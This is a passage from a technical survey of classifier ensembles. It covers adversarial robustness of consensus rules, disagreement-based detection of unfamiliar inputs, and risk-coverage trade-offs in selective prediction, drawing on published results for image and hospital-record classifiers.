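Other methods try to make members vulnerable in different directions. In 2019, Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed gradient alignment loss (GAL), which penalises pairs of members whose gradients point the same way. Abbasi and colleagues object to the amount of computation this takes, since training has to compare every pair on every image. The number of pairs rises from 10 with five members to 45 with ten.

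By the formula from the previous section, an attack on five linear classifiers with perpendicular directions needs a perturbation 2.24 times as long as the margin. If training could make the directions partly opposed, with a cosine of −0.2 between every pair, the factor would rise to 5. At −0.25 the five directions sum to zero, so no perturbation can move an input towards all five boundaries at once.

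Diversity training can lengthen the shortest perturbation that fools every member, but it cannot eliminate such perturbations when the members are accurate. If all members correctly classify a photograph of a cat and one of a truck, changing the first into the second takes the input across every member's decision boundary, so at least one direction from the cat photograph crosses them all. The same applies to deep networks, although their gradients at the original image may point in opposite directions.

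Low gradient similarity also says little about transfer unless the members are smooth. This is the main theoretical result behind TRS, a 2021 training method that rewards both properties, and a short calculation shows why. Let g be the gradient of a second member's loss J, and let β limit how fast that gradient can change. A perturbation δ computed on the first member then raises the second member's loss to at most

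J(x + δ) ≤ J(x) + g · δ + (β/2) · ‖δ‖²

If δ is perpendicular to g, the middle term is zero, but with a large β the last term still allows the loss to rise steeply, even though the gradients are perpendicular at x. This fits the nearly perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues measured on ImageNet in networks whose boundaries were close together. The bound concerns a perturbation made for one member, whereas a joint attack chooses δ to follow both gradients, so the middle term is not zero.

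DVERGE (2020) works with features instead of gradients. For example, it slightly changes a photograph of a dog until one member's internal representation of it resembles that of a ship, then trains the other members to label the changed image "dog". Each member thus learns to resist what misleads the others, which should reduce the transfer of attacks between members. However, DVERGE still trains against attacks on one member at a time, and an attacker who has every member's weights has no reason to stick to such attacks.

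### When smoother members become more alike

"Smooth" can also refer to how fast a network's output changes as its input changes. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. A low L makes a network harder to fool, so it seems desirable for every member.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found that lowering the Lipschitz constant L made individual networks more robust, but that perturbations then transferred more readily between them. One possible reason is that a smaller L leaves the members less room to react differently. If two members give the same output for an image, a perturbation of length ε can make their outputs differ by at most 2Lε.

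Whether smoothing helps the ensemble depends on which effect is larger. Suppose an attack on one member succeeds on 90% of images and 40% of these successful perturbations also fool a second member, so that both fail on 36% of images. If smoothing cuts the attack's success rate to 50% but raises the share that also fool the second member to 80%, both fail on 40%. An ensemble that requires both members to agree is then slightly easier to fool, even though each member is much harder to fool.

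The LOTOS training method is designed to keep the benefit without this drawback. A network layer amplifies some directions in its input more than others, and LOTOS makes the most amplified directions in corresponding layers of different members perpendicular to each other. All members can then be smooth while each reacts most strongly to different changes in the input. Like gradient separation, LOTOS is meant to reduce transfer between members, so only a joint attack can measure how much it adds to a consensus rule.

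### Defences since 2024

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from 2024, combined predictions from several layers of one network, using noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr re-evaluated it later that year and found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions hid gradients useful to an attacker. Standard adaptive attack techniques removed most of its reported robustness on CIFAR-10.

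In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) trained five networks on images with different amounts of random noise and added noise again at test time. They combined the outputs using either a weighted average or the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the networks' predictions. The method also produces certificates, which, unlike the paper's evidence on transfer, do not depend on any attack.

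For that test, they computed perturbations against one network at a time and measured the success rate across the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.03, attacks succeeded 46.0% of the time against the weighted version and 60.1% against an earlier ensemble. The rate for a single network was 96.6%, but that attack targeted the same network it was tested on, so the comparison mostly shows that direct attacks work better than transferred ones.

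A success rate of 46% is high for an attack that targets only one of the five members. An adaptive attack would target all five and average the gradient over many draws of the noise, a standard technique against randomised defences. The members were also trained on a teacher network's outputs, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that sharing a teacher made their digit classifiers easier to fool jointly. Attacking one member at a time would not reveal such an effect.

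In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used a more demanding test. In their two-member system, a fixed classifier chooses a class, and the system answers only if a second network, the verifier, gives that class enough probability. This is close to a 2-of-2 rule, with thresholds set to reject about 5% of ordinary images.

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, so at first the two share every weakness. Training then generates perturbations that make the classifier predict a chosen wrong class and the verifier predict any wrong class. The verifier learns to label these images correctly. As it improves, training has to find new perturbations that fool both networks.

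Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the system with attacks on both networks at once. The table gives the share of perturbations that fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier and that the system then accepted. Perturbations are limited to the usual 8 per pixel unless stated otherwise.

| System and attack | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Threshold on the classifier's own confidence | 99.4% |
| Classifier and verifier, projected gradient descent | 57.2% |
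| Classifier and verifier, two attacks not used in training | 57.1% and 57.5% |
| Classifier and verifier, L2 attack of length up to 3 | 95.6% |

In a separate comparison, removing the adaptive perturbations from the verifier's training raised the acceptance rate from 53.8% to 99.8%. A second network that learns only from ordinary images therefore adds almost no protection here, although this one began as a copy and members trained from scratch might do somewhat better. The improvement from adaptive perturbations also came with lower accuracy on ordinary images, as the verifier classified 85.7% of them correctly, compared with 93.4% for the classifier.

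The attack on the classifier nearly always succeeded, so the system gave a wrong answer on roughly half of all test images. By comparison, a single network that Mądry and colleagues trained on perturbed images in 2017 kept 50.0% accuracy at this limit against a short attack. By 2023, the best such networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a standard set of strong attacks, had passed 70%, so they were wrong on fewer than 30% of attacked images while answering every input. This suggests that a developer with a fixed budget should first make one member as robust as possible. It does not show that verification is a bad idea, because the RobustBench networks were much larger than the verifier and learned from far more images.

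Under unanimity, the most robust member protects the whole ensemble from wrong answers, because the ensemble can be wrong only when that member is wrong too. It protects only against the kinds of perturbation it can resist. The L2 attack in the table shows this, although its perturbations were larger as well as different in kind. A CIFAR-10 perturbation within the limit of 8 per pixel has an L2 length of at most 1.74.

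## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs by disagreement

A consensus rule should have an easier task with unfamiliar inputs than against an attacker, because nobody has searched for a version of the input on which the members agree. This approach depends on training determining the members' answers near the training examples but not elsewhere. Far from those examples, chance differences between training runs should then matter more, and the members should predict different classes.

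### Five members labelling at random

The chance-agreement figures given earlier for digits and hospital records assume the best case, in which the members have nothing in common on unfamiliar inputs. If each of n members picks one of K classes at random, the probability that all pick the same class is

P(all n agree) = K · (1/K)ⁿ = 1/Kⁿ⁻¹

For any k greater than n/2, the probability that at least k agree is

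P(at least k agree) = K · Σ C(n, j) · (1/K)ʲ · (1 − 1/K)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

The factor K appears because the members can agree on any of the K classes. The table gives the results for five members.

| Classes | All five agree | At least four agree | At least three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.25% | 37.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.46% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.000001% | 0.0005% | 0.1% |

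Label agreement alone is therefore a weak filter in two-class tasks, and it is weaker still when the members tend to predict the same class. For example, if five members each independently predict survival for 80% of meaningless records, all five agree on 33% of the records and at least four agree on 74%.

A confidence threshold helps if the members often have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose each of five members in a two-class task independently predicts a class at random and exceeds the threshold on a random half of these inputs. The 5-of-5 rule then accepts 0.2% of them instead of 6.25%, and the 4-of-5 rule accepts 3.1% instead of 37.5%. If all five members exceed the threshold on the same half of the inputs, the rates only halve, to 3.1% and 18.8%.

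### Why members can agree away from the data

Real members scatter less than this, partly because a classifier's form determines how it extrapolates. Suppose several simple classifiers learn to sort numbers into "low" and "high" from examples between 0 and 1, with the true boundary at 0.5. Each puts its boundary between 0.48 and 0.52, so they disagree only around 0.5, in the middle of the training data. They all classify 100 as "high" with near-total confidence.

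Deep networks are more flexible, but Hein and colleagues' theorem implies that common image networks also become extremely confident far from the data in almost every direction. The theorem applies to each network separately, so two networks could still confidently predict different classes. A confidence threshold no longer rejects inputs there, so label agreement is the only protection left.

Members also learn similar features, which makes unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data hard to reject. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) tested networks trained on digits with images of letters. The networks agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters that look less like digits. If an "I" is just a vertical stroke, well-trained members should classify it as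 a 1, and adding more members will not help the ensemble reject it.

### Deep ensembles

The networks in that experiment formed a "deep ensemble", which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed as a simple way to estimate uncertainty. They trained several networks, five by default, on the same data with different starting weights and orders of examples, then averaged their softmax values. Training each network on a random resample of the data instead made the results worse.

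"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" tested digit networks on letters, house-number networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, and ImageNet dog networks on the dataset's other categories. Uncertainty on unknown classes generally increased with the number of members. On a mixture of digits and letters, where every answer to a letter counts as an error, the ensemble's answers above a high confidence threshold were more accurate than those from Monte Carlo dropout. That method takes less compute and runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off.

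These results concern the averaged prediction, which can be uncertain for two different reasons:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The disagreement term, known as mutual information, is zero when all members give the same softmax values. If two members both give 0.5 to each of two classes, the averaged prediction has an entropy of one bit, all of it from the uncertainty in the individual predictions. If one member instead gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives the reverse, the average is the same, but 0.92 bits come from disagreement.

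### Disagreement compared with doubt

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how useful each part is. They trained five networks with different random seeds on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine collections of unfamiliar images, including related ImageNet classes, medical images and noise. They also tried the energy score, −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), which is low when at least one of the raw class scores z₁, …, z_K is high. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

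| Score | Mean of nine collections | Related ImageNet classes | Nature photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 62.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Five networks, entropy of the average | 58.0% | 80.9% | 57.2% |
| Five networks, average entropy | 57.5% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
| Five networks, disagreement only | 78.8% | 84.2% | 90.1% |
| One network, energy | 47.7% | 82.6% | 46.2% |
| Five networks, average energy | 43.4% | 80.5% | 40.1% |

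Disagreement alone did worse than the entropy of a single network. Ensemble members have to be confident to disagree strongly, and on most of these images each member was unsure. Disagreement outperformed the other scores only on a collection of images chosen because a network had been confident about them. Every score in the table let through at least 80% of the images from related classes.

Xia and Bouganis offer another explanation for why ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs better than single networks. In their account, each member is an imperfect detector, the members miss different images, and averaging their scores evens out some of the mistakes. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that separately trained networks varied widely in how well they detected unfamiliar inputs and that combining them helped substantially, which fits this explanation.

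The k-of-n rule might do better than the "disagreement only" row suggests. Five low-confidence members can have five different top classes, which blocks a consensus even though their softmax values barely differ and mutual information is close to zero. The rule's confidence threshold also uses each member's own uncertainty, which was a more useful signal than disagreement in this experiment.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found that disagreement adds little information beyond the members' individual uncertainty. They compared CIFAR-10 test photographs with photographs of the same ten classes from another source. Ensembles of five networks disagreed more on the second set, as expected. But among photographs about which the individual members were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same in both sets.

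They also compared four small networks with one larger network that performed about equally well. Both improved on a single small network, mostly on the same photographs. The correlation between the two sets of improvements was 0.81 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.76 on a newer set collected in the same way. Mixing network designs did not make ensembles more robust to such changes in the data than their ordinary accuracy would predict.

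These photographs all belonged to known classes, so the experiments do not measure how members respond to new classes. They do suggest that a rule treating disagreement as novelty will also reject unusual photographs that it could have classified. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes a "full-spectrum" setting that combines handling altered images of known classes with detecting images of unknown ones.

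### Ensembles and single-network detectors

Five members take about five times as much compute to train and run as one. To justify the extra compute, an ensemble should beat a single network that uses a good detection method. Many comparisons use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

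Adding members to the same design usually helps a little. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 had a detection score of 0.953 for house numbers, compared with 0.938 for a single network, but the reported uncertainty for the single network was about as large as the gain. Comparisons with specialised single-network methods give mixed results. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) and *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) each propose a method that needs only one trained network. Their scores can be compared within a row but not between papers.

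| Paper | Unfamiliar images | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Courtroom Analogy* | House numbers | 0.916 | 0.848 |
| *Courtroom Analogy* | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* | House numbers | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* | CIFAR-100 | 0.854 | 0.905 |

The last two rows show the best five-member method. Using ten members instead of five raised its score by only about 0.01, and another five-member method scored 0.843 on house numbers, below the single network. The way a system combines its members can therefore matter more than their number.

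The ranking also depends on how unfamiliar the images are. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) compared an ordinary five-member ensemble with the Gram method, which checks whether the features inside one network occur together as they did in training. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the Gram method reached an AUROC of 1.00 and the ensemble 0.92. With five CIFAR-10 classes as the familiar data and the other five as the unfamiliar data, the Gram method fell to 0.67 and the ensemble to 0.80. *SABRE* (2026) questions the assumption that a detector's benchmark performance will hold in deployment, and such reversals support that doubt.

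### Tests that require agreement

Most of these experiments average the members' scores. In *Herds of Dumb Models*, Mc Guire, Allende and Hernández instead tested a consensus rule on near inputs. They generated small networks with random designs, trained each on a random 20% of the CIFAR-10 training data, and put 128 of them into eight groups of 16. Each group gave a class or answered "I don't know", and the system required all eight groups to agree.

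| | Average group | All eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs | 175.5 | 134 |
| Wrong answers, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs | 3 | 0 |
| Answers given, 300 CIFAR-100 photographs | 43 | 15 |

Requiring unanimity cut answers to CIFAR-100 photographs by about 65% and correct answers to CIFAR-10 photographs by 24%. If the eight groups had answered CIFAR-100 photographs independently, each at its rate of about 14%, all eight would have answered the same photograph about twice in ten million. They actually agreed on 15 photographs, or 5%. By the paper's count, only four of those 15 answers were real mistakes, because CIFAR-100 contains vehicles that fit CIFAR-10's classes.

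The experiment is small, and the published numbers of answers and rejections for the full system do not add up to 300. Zero errors in 134 answers is also compatible with an error rate of about 2%. Even so, the results suggest that requiring unanimity can reject most near inputs, if a user accepts rejecting more than half of the familiar ones too.

Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, tested one system, XEnsemble, on both unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. XEnsemble makes several cleaned versions of an image, for example by smoothing or rotating it, and passes them to a main network and several verification networks. Wei and Liu chose verification networks that tended to disagree with each other. The system rejects an image unless more than half of the predictions agree.

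With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the best version rejected 99.8% of 10,000 photographs from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and 99.6% of 10,000 scene images. With CIFAR-100, it rejected nearly 100% of the Tiny ImageNet photographs and 99.6% of the scene images. Wei and Liu attribute the better result with CIFAR-100 partly to wrong answers scattering over more classes, which is consistent with the random-label calculation. But they also used different networks for CIFAR-100, and the CIFAR-10 rates left little room for improvement.

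Wei and Liu compared XEnsemble with other detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images. XEnsemble had no matching setting, but its published figures suggest that it rejected about 5.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so this difference may not matter much. A bigger concern is that Tiny ImageNet includes cats, dogs and sports cars, which CIFAR-10 networks ought to recognise. XEnsemble rejected 99.8% of the collection, so it must have rejected most of those too. It may have been reacting partly to how Wei and Liu shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels.

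The adversarial results depended on what the attacker knew. When the attacks targeted only the main network, the best version corrected or rejected 93% to 100% of the perturbed images, depending on the attack. When Wei and Liu attacked all the networks jointly, without the image-cleaning step, the defence failed every time. A high rejection rate on unfamiliar photographs is therefore no evidence that an ensemble will withstand a joint attack.

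### Training members to disagree on new inputs

Training can encourage ensemble members to disagree on unfamiliar inputs if they don't already do so. An early method, described in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), trains two networks to agree on familiar images and to give different outputs on a supplied set of unfamiliar ones. It then rejects an input if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold. The developer has to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images to supply.

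Țifrea and colleagues replace that set with an unlabelled batch of recent inputs, such as a week of X-rays from a hospital, in which some patients may have a new disease. Starting from a trained classifier, they make each member as follows:

1. Give every input in the batch the same arbitrary label, using a different label for each member.
2. Continue training on the original data and the batch together.
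3. Stop when accuracy on held-out familiar inputs starts to fall.

Suppose the known classes are the digits 0 to 4 and the batch contains some 3s and some 7s. One member is trained to label the whole batch "0", another "1", and a third "2". The original data contain many correctly labelled 3s, which contradict the false labels, but no 7s, so the members learn the false labels for the 7s first. If training stops in time, all three still recognise a 3 but give three different answers for a 7. With too much training, they would start to disagree on the 3s as well.

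To test the method, Țifrea and colleagues split the classes of an image collection in half and treated one half as new. They scored each image by the average difference between the members' softmax values. The last two columns of the table give the share of familiar images that each ensemble accepts when its threshold is set to reject 95% of the new ones.

| Images | AUROC, ordinary ensemble | AUROC, disagreement training | Familiar accepted, ordinary | Familiar accepted, disagreement training |
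|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92 | 0.95 | 69% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 39% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 35% | 41% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is large, but catching 95% of the images from new classes still requires rejecting 43% of the familiar photographs. Some of the gain comes from having seen the new classes. A single network trained only to tell the original data from the batch reached 0.85 on CIFAR-10, better than the ordinary ensemble. But it did worse than the ordinary ensemble on the other two collections, so disagreement training does more than exploit the extra data.

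The method needs a batch that contains at least a few of the unfamiliar inputs it should detect, so it suits an outbreak better than a single unusual case. The batch must be collected before training, so the method cannot judge the first new inputs immediately. In a two-class task, it can train only two ensemble members, because each needs a different label.

Other methods, such as the one proposed in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024), try to do without unfamiliar examples. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) create substitutes by blurring the training images. They work with satellite pictures and spiking networks, which pass on brief pulses instead of continuous values. To save computation, they attach five small classifiers, or "heads", to one trained network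 and leave the rest of the network fixed. Heads trained in the ordinary way tend to give similar answers because they all receive the same features.

During training, each image has a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learn the correct labels for the sharp images, and the loss rewards them for disagreeing on the blurred ones:

L = (average classification loss on sharp images) − 0.3 · (disagreement on blurred images)

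Anumasa and colleagues chose blur after testing several image alterations on five separately trained networks. Mutual information rose from 0.023 on clean images to 0.288 under strong blur, so the training exaggerates the tendency separate networks already have to disagree on blurred images.

The table shows results for a spiking network with a transformer design on one set of unfamiliar aerial images. The novelty score was the highest averaged softmax value, and the last column again uses a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

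| System | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 0.948 | 23.7% |
| Three networks with five heads each, ordinary training | 0.951 | 22.3% |
| Three networks with five heads each, disagreement training | 0.971 | 14.8% |

With a different network design, disagreement training lowered the acceptance rate only from 34.3% to 32.0%. On land-cover classes that resemble the familiar ones, disagreement training made this design worse when disagreement itself was the score. It accepted 39.5% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 36.0% after ordinary training and 31.2% for five separate networks.

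Blur can stand in for unfamiliar inputs only if heads that disagree on blurred images of known classes also disagree on sharp images of new ones. That seems more likely when a new camera or sensor changes an image's texture than when a new class shares its texture with a known one. The training can also make a consensus rule reject blurred images of known land types, which still have correct labels, because the heads have learned to disagree on them.

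## The rejection rate and the accuracy it buys

A consensus rule that rejects attacked and unfamiliar inputs also rejects ordinary ones that the ensemble's members would have classified correctly. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a rejection is compared with an error, and on whether a simpler classifier could be as accurate while answering as many inputs.

### The risk-coverage curve and Chow's rule

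The risk-coverage curve plots selective error (the "risk") against coverage for every confidence threshold. *SelectiveNet* (2019) gives points on this curve for a single CIFAR-10 network that rejects the images with the lowest top softmax value. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the error rate among the images newly rejected at each step.

| Coverage | Selective error | Error rate among newly rejected images |
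|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | |
| 95% | 4.55% | 49% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 34% |
| 85% | 1.78% | 22% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 13% |
| 75% | 0.63% | 7% |

Chow's rule, which goes back to work from 1957 and 1970, says where on the curve to stop. Suppose an error costs L and an abstention costs c. Answering an input x costs L times the probability of error on average, while abstaining always costs c. It is therefore cheaper to answer when

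P(error | x) ≤ c / L

Franc and Paplham (2025) explain in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* that no other rule has a lower expected loss if the true probabilities are known. For example, if the loss from an abstention is a fifth of the loss from an error, this network should reject the groups with error rates of 49%, 34% and 22% and answer the remaining 85% of images.

Whether to reject more images depends on the last column of the table, which gives the error rate among the next images to be rejected, rather than on the selective error. At 90% coverage, the ensemble misclassifies 22% of those next images, so rejecting them may still be worthwhile even though the selective error is only 2.89%.

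The rule also limits when abstaining can make sense. With K classes, the most probable class has probability at least 1/K, so the chance of error from choosing it is at most 1 − 1/K. In a two-class task, abstaining therefore never makes sense if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error.

### Five networks and 544 patients

Salman and colleagues tested their five hospital networks, each 73% to 77% accurate, on about 544 patients, a tenth of the 5,436 records. At confidence thresholds below 0.5, the ensemble classified 88% of these patients with about 81% accuracy under the 4-of-5 rule, and 67% with 86% accuracy under the 5-of-5 rule. The table converts these figures to counts per 100 patients.

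| Rule | Answered | Right | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 67 | 57.6 | 9.4 | 33 |
| 4 of 5 | 88 | 71.3 | 16.7 | 12 |
| Change from loosening the rule | +21 | +13.7 | +7.3 | −21 |

Only 13.7 of the 21 additional answers under the 4-of-5 rule are right, or 65%. The rule's overall accuracy is higher, at 81%, because it includes all the patients on whom the networks were unanimous. By Chow's rule, answering for the additional patients is worthwhile only if an abstention is more than about 0.35 times as bad as an error.

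Salman and colleagues compare the ensemble's 86% accuracy with that of logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. Logistic regression was 78% accurate, but it classified all the patients, including the third that the ensemble rejected. On this full test set, it was more accurate than any of the five networks.

The patients that the ensemble answered were also easier to predict. The published results include precision (the share of predicted deaths that were real) and recall (the share of real deaths predicted). If p is the share of patients who died, then

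1 − accuracy = p · (1 − recall) + p · recall · (1/precision − 1)

For logistic regression, with a precision of 0.692 and a recall of 0.539, the calculated share of patients who died is 31%. Among the patients the ensemble answered for, it is 25%. Predicting survival for everyone would therefore be 69% accurate on all patients and 75% accurate on the answered ones. Logistic regression is 9 points more accurate than this trivial prediction and the ensemble is 11 points more accurate, so the ensemble's advantage over logistic regression shrinks from 8 points to about 2.

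A fair comparison would have logistic regression answer only for the 67% of patients it was most confident about, then compare its accuracy with the ensemble's. To match the ensemble's 86%, logistic regression would have to make at least 12 of its 21.6 errors per 100 patients on the 33 it was least confident about. That would be an error rate of 37% in the rejected third, which seems achievable, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

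The published figures allow a comparison of the total penalty for errors and abstentions. The table gives this penalty per 100 patients, counting each error as 1 and each abstention as the fraction in the first column.

| Cost of an abstention | Refer everyone | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Logistic regression, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 12.7 | 17.9 | 21.6 |
| 0.2 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 19.1 | 21.6 |
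| 0.3 | 30.0 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 21.6 |
| 0.4 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 21.5 | 21.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 21.6 |

The 5-of-5 rule gives the lowest total penalty when an abstention counts as between about 0.14 and 0.35 of an error. The 4-of-5 rule gives the lowest only between 0.35 and 0.40, and above that, using logistic regression on everyone is better. These calculations treat a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad, which a hospital probably would not.

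The test set is too small to fix these limits precisely. The 21 points of extra coverage correspond to about 114 patients, so with sampling error alone, the accuracy on them could be anywhere from about 56% to 74%, and the break-even cost anywhere from 0.26 to 0.44. All the results also come from one random split of the records, and rounding in the published percentages adds a few points of uncertainty.

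*Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) makes the kind of comparison missing here. It tested a three-model ensemble on machine bearings running at a speed absent from the training data, and compared risk-coverage curves by the area under them, where lower is better. Logistic regression, one of the three models, had an area of 0.377 using its own predictions and confidence. Every score based on the full ensemble did worse, because logistic regression performed far better than the other two models at the new speed. A developer might not have known in advance which model would perform best, but the result shows that a consensus can be worse than its best member when averaged over all rejection rates.

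### Disagreement or averaged confidence

A consensus rule rejects inputs on which members disagree, but members can also agree that an input is hard. According to Franc and Paplham, a classifier should reject on total uncertainty if the goal is to avoid errors. Total uncertainty includes both randomness in the outcome and gaps in the training data. If the goal is to find inputs on which more data would have helped, the classifier should reject only on the uncertainty due to those gaps, known as epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement among members is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

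Suppose exactly half of the patients with certain records die within a year, and all five members have learned this. The members agree and more data would not help, yet any prediction will be wrong for half of these patients. A rule meant to prevent errors should reject these cases.

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, examine how much disagreement adds to an ensemble's averaged confidence. In their model, each case has a true class y of +1 or −1 and belongs to either an ordinary or a shifted regime. Member m produces the score

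aₘ = yμ + u + εₘ

and a positive score favours class +1. The constant μ separates the classes. The random term u, with variance s², represents ambiguity that affects all members equally. The term εₘ is noise specific to one member, with variance τ₀² in the ordinary regime and a larger variance τ₁² in the shifted one. Widely scattered scores therefore suggest the shifted regime, where errors are more likely.

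Averaging M members divides the variance of their individual noise by M but does nothing to u. Scatter thus reveals mainly the kind of noise that averaging already reduces. For cases with the same average score, Bernardino and Aparicio prove that the regime can change the probability of error by at most

0.23 · (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M · s²)

With s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3 and τ₁ = 0.9, this limit is 0.22 for three members and 0.013 for 50. Adding members makes the shifted regime easier to recognise, but knowing the regime is then less useful for predicting whether the ensemble is wrong.

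They also simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members with five ratios of τ₁ to τ₀. A reviewer checked the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty score, and the choice of score did not change the ensemble's labels. In all 40 settings, disagreement alone (the mutual information described earlier) caught fewer errors than the entropy of the averaged prediction, by 13 to 65 percentage points. When τ₁ was six times τ₀, the shortfall was 13 points with three members and 57 points with 50. The best score that used both signals caught at most 3.7 points more errors than entropy alone.

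Ranking cases by how much the ensemble members disagree can be misleading. Suppose all five members give one case a probability of 0.55, while for another case four members give 0.99 and one gives 0.70. Disagreement is zero for the first case and positive for the second, so a reviewer who uses this ranking checks the second case first. But if the averaged probabilities are accurate, the first prediction has a 45% chance of being wrong and the second only about 7%.

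The 13 to 65 points come from simulations without trained networks, so they are not an estimate for any real ensemble. The simulated members are all equally reliable, and their noise is independent once the regime and the shared term are fixed. Real members can share errors in more complicated ways, or differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. The bound also applies to averaged scores, whereas the simulations averaged probabilities.

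Results from trained networks suggest the same thing, though. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks with different random seeds to recognise malignant thyroid lumps. On 5,000 images, the averaged top softmax value ranked errors better than mutual information did. Xia and Bouganis found the same order when they used these signals to detect unfamiliar images.

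The k-of-n rule can account for confidence as well as disagreement, because its threshold p_t can reject the five members at 0.55. In the hospital results, however, p_t was below 0.5 and had no effect, so only the members' labels counted. Five barely confident votes for survival therefore counted as a consensus, while four near-certain votes and one narrow dissent did not. Averaging can also go wrong if it ignores which class each member prefers. One score described in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) averages the members' top softmax values, so two members that are 99% sure of different classes would get a score of 0.99.

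Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) report better results for ensembles in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. Their score combines the ensemble's margin (how clearly it favours one class) with how much each member's prediction changes near the input. Compared with checking a single model, it let far fewer errors through unreviewed but sent moderately more cases to experts. Some of the improvement must come from the extra referrals, so this comparison does not show how much the ensemble would gain if both methods sent the same number of cases to experts.

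### Voting, error correction and adversarial training

Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) ran the best direct test of voting with rejection in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*. They counted correct answers, rejections and wrong answers for three systems on ordinary, unfamiliar and attacked images.

- The voting ensemble has 16 networks and answers if a large enough share of them choose the same class.
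- The code ensemble has 16 networks that predict the bits of a class's codeword, like the defence by Verma and Swami described earlier, but it rejects an image if the resulting string of bits is too far from every codeword.
- Confidence-calibrated adversarial training uses one network. It learns to be confident on ordinary images and to spread its softmax values evenly on perturbed ones, so that a threshold rejects them.

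The codewords come from Reed-Muller codes, which engineers developed in the 1950s to correct errors in transmitted data. Any two codewords differ in at least 8 of the 16 positions, so a string with three wrong bits is still closer to the right codeword than to any other, and the system can correct it. Allowing fewer corrections makes the system reject more inputs. With no corrections, it answers only when the string exactly matches a codeword. Tramèr and colleagues left this variant open when they broke Verma and Swami's defence.

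The table gives percentages for digit classifiers in the order correct / rejected / wrong. The voting ensemble had to be unanimous, the code ensemble could correct one bit, and the single network had a confidence threshold of 0.7. Attacks used projected gradient descent against the system itself, within the stated L∞ limit.

| Input | Voting, 16 of 16 | Code, one correction | Adversarially trained network |
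|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 97.3 / 2.6 / 0.1 | 98.4 / 1.5 / 0.1 | 99.0 / 0.7 / 0.3 |
| Random noise | 0 / 99.8 / 0.2 | 0 / 98.6 / 1.4 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Pictures of clothing | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 88.2 / 11.8 | 0 / 99.9 / 0.1 |
| Attack, limit 0.05 | 85.6 / 12.9 / 1.5 | 90.4 / 8.3 / 1.3 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Attack, limit 0.1 | 50.6 / 39.8 / 9.6 | 74.8 / 21.4 / 3.8 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
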